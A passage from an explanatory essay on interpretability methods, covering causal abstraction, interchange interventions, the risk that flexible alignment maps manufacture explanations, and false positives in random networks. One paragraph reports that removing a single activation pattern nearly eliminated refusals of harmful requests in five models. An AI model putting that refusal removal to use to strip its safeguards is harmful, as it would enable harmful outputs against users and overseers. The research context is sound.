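The team then tested claims about seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights. Most claims were that a small number of attention heads, components that move information between words, were enough to carry the answer on a task such as naming a country's capital. They recorded each claim in advance, along with a prediction of how much testing it would need, then ran interventions on fresh prompts until the evidence was strong enough. They certified 220 of 223 claims, and the amount of testing fell within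 the predicted range 89% of the time. Three models from one family named capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but one needed two heads and the others needed three.

The team registered only claims that had already succeeded in a pilot study with thousands of prompts, so it expected them to be true. The figure of 220 out of 223 therefore doesn't mean that researchers' claims about mechanisms are nearly always right. The usual practice of reading a result off a small sample is less reliable. With 100 prompts per candidate set of heads, claims that were false by half a percentage point passed 38% of the time.

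Interventions on a model's internals also support only narrow claims. If swapping three attention heads changes the answer from Paris to Rome, those heads carry information that determines the answer, but the swap doesn't explain how the model retrieved either capital. Similarly, in five models that refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests, removing one pattern from the activations reduced refusals to at most 1.4%. The refusals depended on that pattern, which refusal rates alone couldn't have shown, but the experiment doesn't show how the models recognised harmful requests.

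### Reading any algorithm into a network

In the four-bit network, two units carry the value of interest. Larger networks often spread a value across many units, so researchers train an alignment map, which converts the activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between runs and convert the result back into activations. The outcome of the swap depends partly on how complicated they let the map be.

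Geiger and colleagues give an example that shows why. A program for the four-bit task works out whether the first pair matches and, separately, the final answer from all four bits. It never checks the second pair on its own, but its two stored values together determine whether that pair matches. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is "yes", the second pair must match. Someone who treats that combination of values as a variable can describe the program as the one that compares both pairs, and the description will correctly predict the effects of changing the variable.

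Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result of this kind. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer of the network keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units and layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
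- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, any algorithm that solves the same task has an alignment map under which it correctly predicts the result of every interchange intervention. Because the map's complexity is unlimited, it can recover the input from the activations, carry out the algorithm itself, and choose new activations that produce the required output. So the map can perform the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

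Their experiments went further than the theorem. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on completing sentences. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. With flexible maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for untrained models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

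The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but training may not find it. On another task, one of three proposed algorithms stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map that Sutter and colleagues tried.

Restricting researchers to simple maps would prevent the worst of this. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, the results for the largest model followed its performance during training much more closely. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

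The result doesn't undermine every intervention. In their circuit studies, He and colleagues swapped whole units and heads directly, without a trained map that could do the computing. But intervening directly on the parts doesn't guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could pass the causal tests for the same network.

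### A dead salmon in the scanner

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had made very many comparisons without correcting for chance, the same problem as with the forty supposed abilities.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a version of BERT with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative. A standard correction removes this artefact, but other false findings are harder to remove because their effects are well above chance, yet no larger than those in a random network. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on random versions of the network.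 If the real network gives a stronger result than all 20 random versions, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%.

A network may also contain several pathways that are each sufficient to produce the same behaviour. The paper calls this overdetermination, and more data can't solve it. Researchers who find one sufficient pathway may wrongly conclude that it is the only one. If they disable it, another may compensate, so they may wrongly conclude that the first did nothing. Two contradictory explanations can both have high interchange intervention accuracy. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits and looking for interventions on which their predictions differ.

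### Predicting new behaviour

Supporters of causal abstraction answer these doubts by preferring explanations that predict what happens in cases not used to find them. Geiger and colleagues argue that researchers can best explore which maps to allow by considering generalisation and prediction.

An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this approach. A flexible map trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with another set, although it did generalise to new sentences with familiar names. A map that works only for its training names has not captured a general way of handling names. As with behavioural tests, the test cases therefore have to differ in kind from the training cases, not just be unseen.

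In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to use a language model's internal variables to predict whether its answers would be correct on inputs unlike those used to develop the prediction method. The tasks included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the internal variables that produce correct answers are present when the model processes the new input. The other, value probing, predicts correctness from the values of those variables.

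Both methods predicted well on familiar kinds of input. On unfamiliar kinds, they predicted better than methods that used features chosen without regard to their causal role. Someone who cares only about a model's outputs therefore has a practical reason to examine its internals.

Success of this kind doesn't make an explanation unique, because another might predict correctness equally well. Predictions about outputs can't settle the original dispute either, because the two four-bit programs agree on every output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic view that an explanation is a model people use for prediction, manipulation or control, and that different purposes may call for different explanations. Researchers who want to find the one algorithm a network uses must first show that the evidence singles it out. In the four-bit network, swapping two hidden units is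 enough to decide between the two ways of pairing the bits, if supporters of both accounts agree beforehand which units to swap.
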